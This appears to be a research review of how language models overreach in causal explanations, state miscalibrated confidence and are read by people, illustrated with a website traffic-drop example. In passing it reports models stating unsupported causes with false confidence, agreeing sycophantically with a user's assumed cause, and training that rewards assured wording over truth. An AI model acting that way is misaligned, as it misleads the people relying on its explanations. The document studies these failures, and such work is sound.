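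Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can give a model more details from which to build a causal explanation. If a student slept badly two days before a deadline, stress is an obvious explanation, but the deadline doesn't show that the student was stressed. They argue that the risk of naming an unsupported cause is highest when there is enough evidence to make an explanation plausible but not enough to establish it.

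If the website's owner mentioned that a competitor had redesigned its site that month, the assistant would have another possible cause to consider but no more reason to believe that any of them was responsible. Separate totals for the rewritten and untouched pages would help much more.

### Telling a model to stay within the evidence

The second set of instructions, the bounded prompt, instructed models to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes they could trace to the data, acknowledge gaps, hedge when the evidence was weak, and separate observations from interpretations. The average score fell by roughly 40%, from 0.168 to 0.098 in StudentLife, from 0.139 to 0.083 in GLOBEM, and from 0.142 to 0.090 in CollegeExperience. Explanations still averaged more than one marked item each.

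GPT-5-nano had the highest overreach scores under the open prompt and improved the most, by about 60%. Qwen improved by only 6% to 18%. Llama overreached more under the bounded prompt in three combinations of dataset and evidence level. In one of them, its score rose from 0.016 to 0.026, a 67% increase but only about one extra mark in every six explanations.

The bounded prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfident wording. It could also make an explanation sound more careful without removing the unsupported part. In one example, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason for a student's low activity, but offered interpretations anyway and got five marks.

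A hedge makes a claim less certain but adds no evidence for it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of "may suggest stress", which still overreaches if nothing in the data points to stress. Similarly, an assistant might tell the website's owner that visitors may have found the new guides harder to read, even though the two totals contain no information about readability. The owner could still spend a week simplifying sentences in response.

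The bounded instructions would not be ideal for the website, though. An assistant limited to causes it could trace to the data could not suggest a ranking update or a drop in demand, because the owner has mentioned neither. These rival explanations are the main reason to doubt that the rewrite was responsible. The prompt also forbids saying that one thing caused another unless the data include both, but the owner's data include both the rewrite and the fall in clicks, so that rule would not stop the assistant from blaming the rewrite.

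### How far to trust the overreach scores

The judge had instructions to ignore outside knowledge, including common sense. If a model suggested that someone who slept badly might be stressed, the judge could count that as an unsupported cause, even though a friend might reasonably raise the same possibility. Some of what the judge scored as overreach may therefore be sensible suggestions, particularly where the model presented them as things to check.

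On the other hand, the open prompt encouraged more caution than an ordinary question would. It instructed models to flag weak or missing evidence, and its attached rules included a reminder to avoid unwarranted causal certainty. People who ask an assistant why they slept badly rarely add such instructions, so they may get more overreach than these models produced. The study doesn't show which of these two biases is larger.

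Two of the researchers also scored 100 explanations themselves. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and 86.3% of the time on individual items. Some of the agreement on individual items is expected by chance, because most items apply to few explanations. If each person had marked 15% of the items at random, they would still have agreed on about 75% of them. Their overall scores correlated strongly (0.817), which suggests they had a similar idea of which explanations were worse. These figures compare the two researchers with each other, so they do not measure how often either would have agreed with Claude.

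I would put more weight on the comparison between prompts than on the absolute scores.

 The same judge scored both, so a judge that was too strict would have raised the scores for both prompts.

### Mistaking related things for causes

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a direct cause from other kinds of relationship. The study used six published causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) on subjects such as medicine, ecology and industrial equipment. For each pair of variables, A and B, it asked 12 open-weight models whether A directly causes B and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. With five versions of the prompt, the study asked about 2.5 million questions.

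Suppose exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. Exposure then causes the positive test only indirectly, through infection. A model can go wrong by treating this link as direct, or by reversing cause and effect and treating the positive test as the cause of the infection.

| Relationship in the published graph | Models said A directly causes B | Share of those wrong answers with confidence of 80 or more |
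|---|---|---|
| A causes B only through something else | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair with no direct link from A to B | 28.2% | 78.4% |

Both errors would matter for the website. An assistant could blame the rewrite for a loss caused by moving the guides to new addresses, or for the earlier decline that had prompted the rewrite.

Models made these errors at a higher rate when the two variables were causally related, but about 89% of the wrong "yes" answers were in the last row because it contains far more pairs. That row combines pairs of unrelated variables with pairs that share a common cause. The results therefore don't show how often models mistake confounding for causation, which is one of the main risks in the website case.

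The models tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. As a predictor of correctness, their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.358 for the smaller models (4 to 14 billion parameters) and 0.448 for the larger ones (31 to 72 billion), where 0.5 is chance.

Part of this may come from how the models used the confidence scale. The larger models answered 79.4% of the questions correctly, and their Brier score was 0.320. Stating 100% confidence every time would have given a better score, 0.206, since only the wrong answers would have added to it. Many correct answers must therefore have come with low confidence. A confidence of 10 on a "no" answer might represent a 10% chance of a causal link, but the scoring treats it as 10% confidence in the "no". This mismatch would not explain the high confidence of the wrong "yes" answers.

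Kumar and colleagues got better results when they measured confidence by the share of the five prompts that led to the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.772 for the larger models. Keeping only the links on which at least four of the five prompts agreed raised the share that appeared in the published graph from 25.0% to 33.1%, so about two thirds of the remaining links were still absent from it.

The advantage of agreement was not statistically significant, but no result could have been with only six datasets. The smallest p-value this test can produce is then 2/64, or about 0.031, and it requires one method to beat another on all six. Correcting for six comparisons between methods raises that minimum to 0.1875, the smallest value in the paper.

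How often a model names a false cause also depends on how the question is asked. In a further test, four models chose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". On average across four graphs, Llama-3.3-70B found 7.6% of the true links with the original yes-or-no question and 79.5% with the three options. But on the largest graph, it also chose a causal direction for 91.0% of the pairs that had no direct link. Phi-4, a smaller model, did so for 13.2%.

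The published graphs may omit some real causal links, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. The test also concerns general knowledge rather than specific cases. For example, rewriting a page can reduce its search traffic, but that doesn't show whether a particular rewrite did.

### Settling on one cause too early

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 software faults with known causes from two cloud applications. For each fault, the models received the alerts it had triggered and had access to a map of how the application's parts were connected. They had to rank three possible causes, giving the faulty part and the type of fault for each. The study included 48,000 runs across different ways of organising the task and presenting the information.

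At best, a model's first choice was correct 31% of the time in the smaller application and 3.5% of the time in the larger one. Random guessing would have been correct 2% and 0.1% of the time. The models had therefore learned something from the alerts, but the cause they ranked first was usually wrong.

To find out how the models went wrong, the researchers listed 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Runs contained about five types on average. Some of the most common were weak evidence, invented evidence and causal claims that neither the alerts nor the map supported.

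One of the 16 types of failure is anchoring, in which a model fixes on one hypothesis too early and neglects the alternatives. It was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models. Runs with anchoring were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct, a relative drop of at least 45%. For example, if runs without anchoring were right 40% of the time, runs with it would be right at most 22% of the time. Three other failures had similarly strong links to wrong answers: choosing evidence arbitrarily, repeating steps without progress and failing to revise a belief after contrary evidence.

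These figures do not establish that anchoring caused the wrong answers. Difficulty could be a confounder, because a difficult fault might make a model both more likely to fix on one idea and more likely to be wrong. Still, anchoring could do harm. For example, an assistant that had settled on the rewrite as the cause might check the guides' search positions, find that they had dropped and treat this as confirmation. A ranking update would also have lowered them, but the assistant would only notice this if it were still considering an update.

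Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often gave second and third hypotheses with little support because the task required three. Asking for several causes therefore does not guarantee that a model has seriously considered each one. They also found that removing alerts based on traces, which record calls between parts of the application, often made the answers more accurate, while removing alerts based on logs or performance measurements made them less accurate.

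The person asking the question can also suggest a cause. An owner who writes "my traffic fell after I rewrote the guides" has already pointed to the rewrite. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in heavy-vehicle software and tries to limit the influence of such suggestions. It first separates the symptoms from any theory in the fault report. Several AI analysts see only the symptoms, while another tests the theory and must look for evidence both for and against it. The system then compares the theory with the other hypotheses on equal terms.

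That system ranks hypotheses partly by how many analysts proposed each one. If the analysts run on the same model, several may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

### Causes assigned in hindsight

Researchers sometimes use a model's causal explanations as training data, although nobody knows whether they are correct. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and prices reflect how likely those events seem. The goal was to predict how prices would respond to news, but no record shows which event moved a price. The researchers therefore gave a language model the day's news and the prices before and after, and had it choose the event that best explained the change, or a "null event" if nothing in the news seemed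 responsible. A second model then learned to make the same choices without seeing the later price.

Yu and colleagues consider the first model's judgments reliable and note that it usually strongly favoured one event, but a model can strongly favour the wrong event. Their system predicted the direction of price changes on one market, Kalshi, about 4% better than alternatives such as GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that the explanations contained useful information, although a forecast can be correct even when the explanation behind it is wrong. If the first model repeatedly attributed unrelated price changes to one prominent article, the training data would contain no correct answers to expose the mistake.

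The researchers acknowledge part of the problem. Their method assumes that one event explains each change and that the news is not itself a reaction to the market. If the second assumption fails, they say, the system should be considered a predictive model, not one that identifies causes. The null event is still useful because it allows the model to output that nothing in particular happened. That could be the right answer for both the students' unusual days and the website's fall in clicks.

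### What this means for newer models

The studies of overreach, causal links and software faults tested small or open-weight models, and the rates they found varied widely with the model, the instructions and the form of the question. They therefore do not establish how often the leading models of 2026 name unsupported causes.

The evidence is also mixed on whether better models will overreach less. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, larger models did better on five of the six graphs but still claimed far too many direct links. GPT-5-nano overreached more than the two smaller open models under the open prompt, but improved most when told to stay within the evidence. More capable models might write fuller, more speculative explanations by default but also be better at following instructions not to, though three models are too few to establish that pattern.

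*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tests newer models for anchoring by comparing versions of the same search task in which either a wrong or a right candidate answer comes first. Putting the wrong candidate first raised the rate at which Anthropic's Opus gave that wrong answer by 26 percentage points, or 23 with some doubtful cases excluded. The increase was about 20 points for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and about 7 for GLM-5. For Fable 5, so many runs were missing that the effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 8.5 points to an increase of 28.5.

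These were search tasks with checkable answers, so the results don't show how often the same models name unsupported causes. But they give a reason to test whether an assistant would still blame the rewrite if the owner mentioned it last or left it out of the first question.

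## Why do models sound equally sure of strong and weak conclusions?

An assistant that sees only two weekly totals could reply that it can't tell why clicks fell. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models seldom do this, including how developers test and train them and how a model's internal confidence relates to the words it produces. The way the owner asks the question may also matter.

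### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right.

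A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, guessing pays only above 50%. To make guessing pay only above some threshold t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

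In the Bayesian calculation for the website, the timing of the fall gave the rewrite a probability of 43%. After the evidence about search positions and demand, lower demand had 67%. An assistant would earn these average scores for naming the most probable cause at each stage:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Naming the rewrite at 43% | Naming demand at 67% | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0 |
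| 1 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.28 | −0.32 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its grading guide than a fair answer that contains invented facts. So a model that always guesses will usually rank above an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Giving a model access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing conclusive.

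The mathematics is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them, so the paper does not measure how much of models' behaviour the mathematics explains. The size of the effect depends on how far developers train and select models for these scores.

The argument is also a better explanation of why a model gives an answer at all than of why the answer sounds certain. A benchmark that checks only which option the model chose gives "probably B" the same mark as "certainly B", so it neither rewards nor penalises hedging. If models mostly use confident wording, something other than this kind of grading must favour it.

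### Training on people's preferences

Human taste is one candidate. After a model has learned from example answers, developers often train it further on people's preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen response a higher score R, usually by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

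where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that earn high scores. Nothing in this formula refers to truth. If annotators tend to choose the more assured of two equally good answers, the reward model will learn to score assurance highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this problem in nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions expressed any certainty or doubt. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that sounded certain were right 53% of the time and answers that sounded doubtful 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but nearly half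 of the answers that sounded certain were wrong. After comparing models and data from different stages of training, Zhou and colleagues identified training on human feedback as a key contributor to this overconfidence, and found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models more directly by adding different confidence scores to two otherwise identical copies of a response, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the original dataset had marked the response as the worse of a pair. When the researchers put the low confidence score on the better response and the high one on the worse response, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than before.

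This is good evidence of a bias in those reward models, but the evidence concerns numerical confidence scores at the end of answers. Preference data rarely contain such scores, and a reward model might respond quite differently to "may" than to "Confidence: 2".

The effect on the language models themselves is less clear. On one set of common-sense questions, models that had gone through preference training gave mostly high confidence scores, while their earlier versions gave a wider range of scores. Leng and colleagues conclude that standard preference training worsens calibration. But calibration error for Llama3-8B, one of the two models they trained, fell in nine of twelve comparisons, mainly because accuracy improved. On school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its expected calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model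 was overconfident at every level, its average confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

Before preference training, this model's confidence was already close to the top of the scale and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.65 across the tests. Preference training therefore did not create the model's uniform confidence, though it may have made it slightly worse.

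One of the researchers' corrections to the reward cut calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.173 to 0.046, which also suggests that the reward influences how much confidence a model states. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.582 to 0.584.

### Comparing wording with internal confidence

A model may also have information about its uncertainty that its wording doesn't express. Language models calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters give a direct estimate of the model's internal confidence. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, these probabilities matched the model's accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

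Token probabilities are harder to use for open-ended answers because a model assigns separate probabilities to different wordings of the same claim, such as "The rewrite caused the drop" and "clicks fell because of the new text." Researchers therefore often ask a model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, sampled 20 further answers to each question. Their measure of internal confidence is one minus the share of those answers that contradict the original claim. They also scored decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Another language model assigned these scores, which broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". Faithful calibration is the agreement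 between the two quantities, averaged over the n claims in an answer:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i\,\right|$$

Suppose five of 20 sampled answers contradict the claim that the rewrite caused the fall in clicks. Internal confidence is then 0.75. If the assistant states the claim flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.75. If it writes "probably" and readers take that to mean 70%, its faithfulness is 0.95.

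A model that never hedges can get a high average on this measure if it is usually confident. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten levels of internal confidence and weighted each level equally, so that a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. With a plain prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored from 0.52 to 0.57 because they never hedged. Telling models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to internal confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated others without hedging even though their answers varied.

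Those models are now old, but later researchers have kept the basic method. *MetaFaith* (2025) adds the rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which shows whether a model's wording is firmer when its confidence is higher, even if all of the wording is too firm.

### What hedges mean on a model's own terms

Scores for decisiveness depend on how people understand words, but a model might consistently use "perhaps" for answers it gives almost every time. A reader who knew this habit could then interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to use no more than one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they then calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it, again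 using repeated samples.

Different hedges had similar average confidence. The researchers measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a model's hedges had a mean confidence of 0.8, a coefficient of 0.2 would mean a standard deviation of 0.16. The coefficients ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and were lowest for two of the newer models, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The models' confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1 within a task, so different hedges could have expressed very different levels of confidence.

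For four of the five models shown here, agreement between datasets on the order of the hedges fell sharply when the researchers stopped counting the absence of a hedge as a category. With that category included, the order had looked more stable. If "probably" went with higher confidence than "perhaps" in one dataset, it usually did so in others.

| Model | Spread between hedges | Rank agreement, including unhedged sentences | Rank agreement, hedges only |
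|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether they hedge is therefore a better sign of internal confidence than which hedge they use. If an assistant tells the website's owner that the cause was "probably the rewrite, possibly a ranking update", the owner may learn very little about the model's confidence from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

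A reader would also have trouble learning how much confidence a model's hedges indicate. When Liu and Cohan used the model's average confidence for a hedge in one dataset to predict its confidence in new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. For questions from other datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. Larger models used hedges more consistently but did not separate them more clearly. Telling the model in the prompt that it had good insight into its own uncertainty narrowed the spread further in all four models they tried, in one case from 0.29 to 0.13.

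The study focused on answers whose hedges are easy to isolate. A long causal analysis can express doubt in other ways, such as by listing rival explanations, and Liu and Cohan note that counting hedges may miss this.

### Telling strong reasons from weak ones

Better wording would not help if the model had misjudged the strength of the evidence. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models could rank reasons for and against a causal claim. For each of 1,970 pairs of cause and effect, a model received one factor that strengthened the link and one that weakened it. It wrote two stronger and two weaker versions of each, and later had to rank all ten factors.

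The better models were good at telling strengthening factors from weakening ones. GPT-4o placed the strengthening factor higher in 96% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Ranking factors within each group was harder. GPT-4o kept the original order in about 66% of pairs of strengthening factors and 61% of pairs of weakening ones (Kendall's tau of 0.32 and 0.23), where chance is again 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 80% and 72%.

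If the same applies to the website, a model could recognise that both the timing of the fall and a separate loss on the rewritten pages point towards the rewrite, but might not reliably recognise how much stronger the second piece of evidence is. That alone could produce similar confidence in strong and weak conclusions. But the study measures only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A low score could also mean that the model failed to write factors that clearly differed in strength. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

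### Questions that presuppose the cause

The owner might ask, "Why did the rewrite hurt us?", already assuming that it did. An assistant can helpfully suggest that the new titles are duller, that important search terms have disappeared or that the text is harder to read. If it hedged each suggestion, the answer would look cautious, but none of the hedges would apply to the assumption that the rewrite caused the fall.

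A faithfulness score could miss this too, because it compares confidence with wording only for the claims in an answer, and an answer may rely on the owner's assumption without stating it.

The owner's suspicion is evidence only if it rests on something the assistant doesn't already know. Suppose the owner has noticed complaints about the new guides, and would be twice as likely to suspect the rewrite if it was to blame as if it wasn't. That would raise the probability that the rewrite is to blame from 43% to about 60%. If the suspicion comes only from the two totals and the date, the probability should stay at 43%, because that figure already includes them. An assistant that became more confident because of the owner's phrasing would be counting the same evidence twice.

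Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, could make this worse. If annotators like answers that confirm their own views, preference training could reward agreement in the same way as assured wording. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* offers only indirect evidence that a user's phrasing can steer the answer, because its anchoring experiments changed the order of the candidates and didn't have a user assert that one was right.

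Researchers could directly test whether a question's wording affects a model's causal advice. They could give the model the same two click totals, ask either "Why did clicks fall?" or "Why did the rewrite hurt us?", and count how often it attributes the drop to the rewrite. Since the evidence is the same, any consistent difference would come from the wording.

Repeating only the leading question would not reveal the problem, because all 20 sampled answers would start from the same assumption and might well all give the rewrite as the cause.

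### When a model repeats the same mistake

Repeated sampling has this weakness even with a neutral question, because it measures how much a model's answers vary and adds no new evidence about the website. Suppose the assistant blames the rewrite in all 20 samples. Its internal confidence is then 1, and a flat statement that the rewrite caused the fall is faithful to that confidence. Yet based on the timing, the chance that the rewrite was the cause is only 43%.

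This could happen even if a model had worked out the right probabilities. If it always names the most probable cause, it will name the rewrite every time. The share of samples that name each cause matches the probabilities only if the model picks causes in proportion to them. Grading without a penalty discourages that. Always naming the rewrite earns 0.43 points on average, while picking each of the four causes as often as it is probable earns

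$$0.43^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.32$$

A model that learned to maximise its score would give the same answer each time, so repeated samples would no longer show its uncertainty. This follows from the scoring rule, but it doesn't tell us how far real training has this effect.

It is also hard to decide whether two causal claims disagree. If the rewrite is given as the cause in one sample and lower demand is given as a contributing cause in another, both can be true. A judge that checks only for contradictions could count the second answer as agreement and overstate the model's confidence.

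Asking a model the same question several times can expose guesswork, but the model may also repeat the same wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues give an example of each. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, but it always answered two or three, so at least five answers agreed on the same wrong number.

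They trace these errors to different sources. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so a model that hasn't learned it has no pattern to follow, and its guesses scatter. The counting error arose because the model processes text in chunks of several letters, which makes it poorly suited to the task. Mistaken causal explanations are probably often more like the counting error. When a fall follows a rewrite, the rewrite is the obvious explanation, and a model can give it every time.

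In the causal-graph tests by Kumar and colleagues, too, most of the links that answers to different prompts agreed on were missing from the published graphs. Agreement between samples is therefore only weak evidence that a conclusion is right, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the source of confident errors inside the model. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its probability was at least 50%. Such errors can persist across repeated samples, since a model that gives a wrong option a probability of 90% will choose it in about 18 of 20 samples.

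The models contain many attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text. The researchers estimated which heads contributed to confident errors and which did not help with confident correct answers. They then switched off some heads from both groups, typically six to eight in total. This gave a calibration error of 0.037 to 0.038 on one set of medical questions, compared with 0.056 to 0.060 for temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one setting. The differences were smaller on a general-knowledge test, for example 0.049 against 0.057 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gains are within the variation between repeated runs.

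These results suggest that confident errors depend partly on identifiable components, but they don't isolate a part of the model that produces overconfidence. When Ren and colleagues switched off only the heads they had linked to confident errors, Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge test fell from about 60% to 20%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Those heads must also contribute to correct answers. The tests had fixed options and known answers, so they don't show whether the same heads matter when a model writes its own explanation for a fall in traffic.

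## How do people read the confidence an AI expresses?

Even if an assistant's wording matched its internal confidence, the website's owner might still overestimate or underestimate that confidence. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI answers that express confidence with different phrases, labels or percentages. Some studies measured how much people believed the answers, while others measured whether people followed them or made good decisions. A change in one of these outcomes doesn't always come with a similar change in the others.

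### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, but not the probability that the model assigned to the answer. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) answered short trivia questions.

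Of the participants, 122 saw the models' usual explanations. The others saw explanations with altered wording. The last column of the table covers the cases in which that wording happened to match the model's internal confidence.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, usual explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Expected calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
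| | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | Expected calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Expected calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

When people read the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished them fairly well. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On the exam questions, people were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy, though the difference was small for GPT-4o mini.

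Some of the overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a roughly even spread of internal confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, though.

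### What wording and length change

Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording by having the models explain why they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. For all three models, people's estimates fell clearly with each step down in stated confidence. However, the instructions also changed the content of the explanations, because a model told to explain why it is unsure will produce reasons. One GPT-3.5 explanation opened with doubt about answer A and ended by stating that the answer was D. People may have reacted to such reasons as well as to the words "not sure".

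The researchers also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the level of certainty in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

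An assistant could explain the website's drop from 10,000 to 8,000 clicks in one sentence or two pages. If the owner reacts as these people did, the longer explanation will seem more credible, even if both rest on the same two totals.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both calibration and discrimination, but no participant saw an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues mixed all three levels of wording at random, then kept only the ratings in which the wording suited the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649. Both are still better than the results for the usual explanations, but by less than the table suggests.

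### Whether people act on a hedge

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to hedged answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

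The AI was right on four of the eight questions. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right.

| Outcome | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
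| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. These results don't establish that first-person hedges work better, because agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups. Within the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

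Hedges improved people's accuracy even though they were placed at random. People in the first-person group were correct about as often when the AI hedged (75.7%) as when it didn't (73.6%), and in both cases more often than the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges seems to have made people more careful with every answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

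The AI was wrong half the time, so caution was bound to help, and the people with no AI did best. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste people's time and might lead them to reject good answers.

### One phrase, many probabilities

A word like "likely" doesn't specify a number, so readers have to supply one. They may base it on how they use the word, what they already believe about the claim and how serious the outcome would be. They may also disagree about what the word applies to. "The rewrite is the likely cause" could mean that the rewrite probably caused the entire loss of 2,000 clicks, or only that it probably contributed to it.

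Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. On average, readers took "likely" to mean a 65.5% probability, but their estimates varied widely. In one of the studies, by Beyth-Marom (1982), the middle half of the estimates for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%.

Suppose two owners at the ends of that range read that the rewrite is the likely cause. Both assume that if the rewrite was to blame, restoring the old guides would have a 70% chance of working. One then puts the overall chance of success at 39% and the other at 60%, so they could reasonably make opposite decisions after reading the same sentence.

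Weak hedges cause a different problem, which is that they can make an unlikely explanation sound too probable. On average, people interpret "possible" as a probability of 0.464. In the Bayesian calculation for the website, a ranking update ended up with a probability of 10%. An assistant could truthfully call that possible, but a typical reader would think it several times as probable as it is.

The table is too rough for fine distinctions. It gives both "absolutely certain" and "almost certain" a value of 0.92, apparently because the values come from different studies, one of which used a seven-point scale that Duan and colleagues converted to probabilities.

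They also compared the human averages with values for GPT-4o. They gave the model a list of phrases to use in its answers, and then fitted a value to each phrase according to how well it predicted whether the answer was right. These are some of the values from a set of science exam questions:

| Phrase | Average human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
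| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

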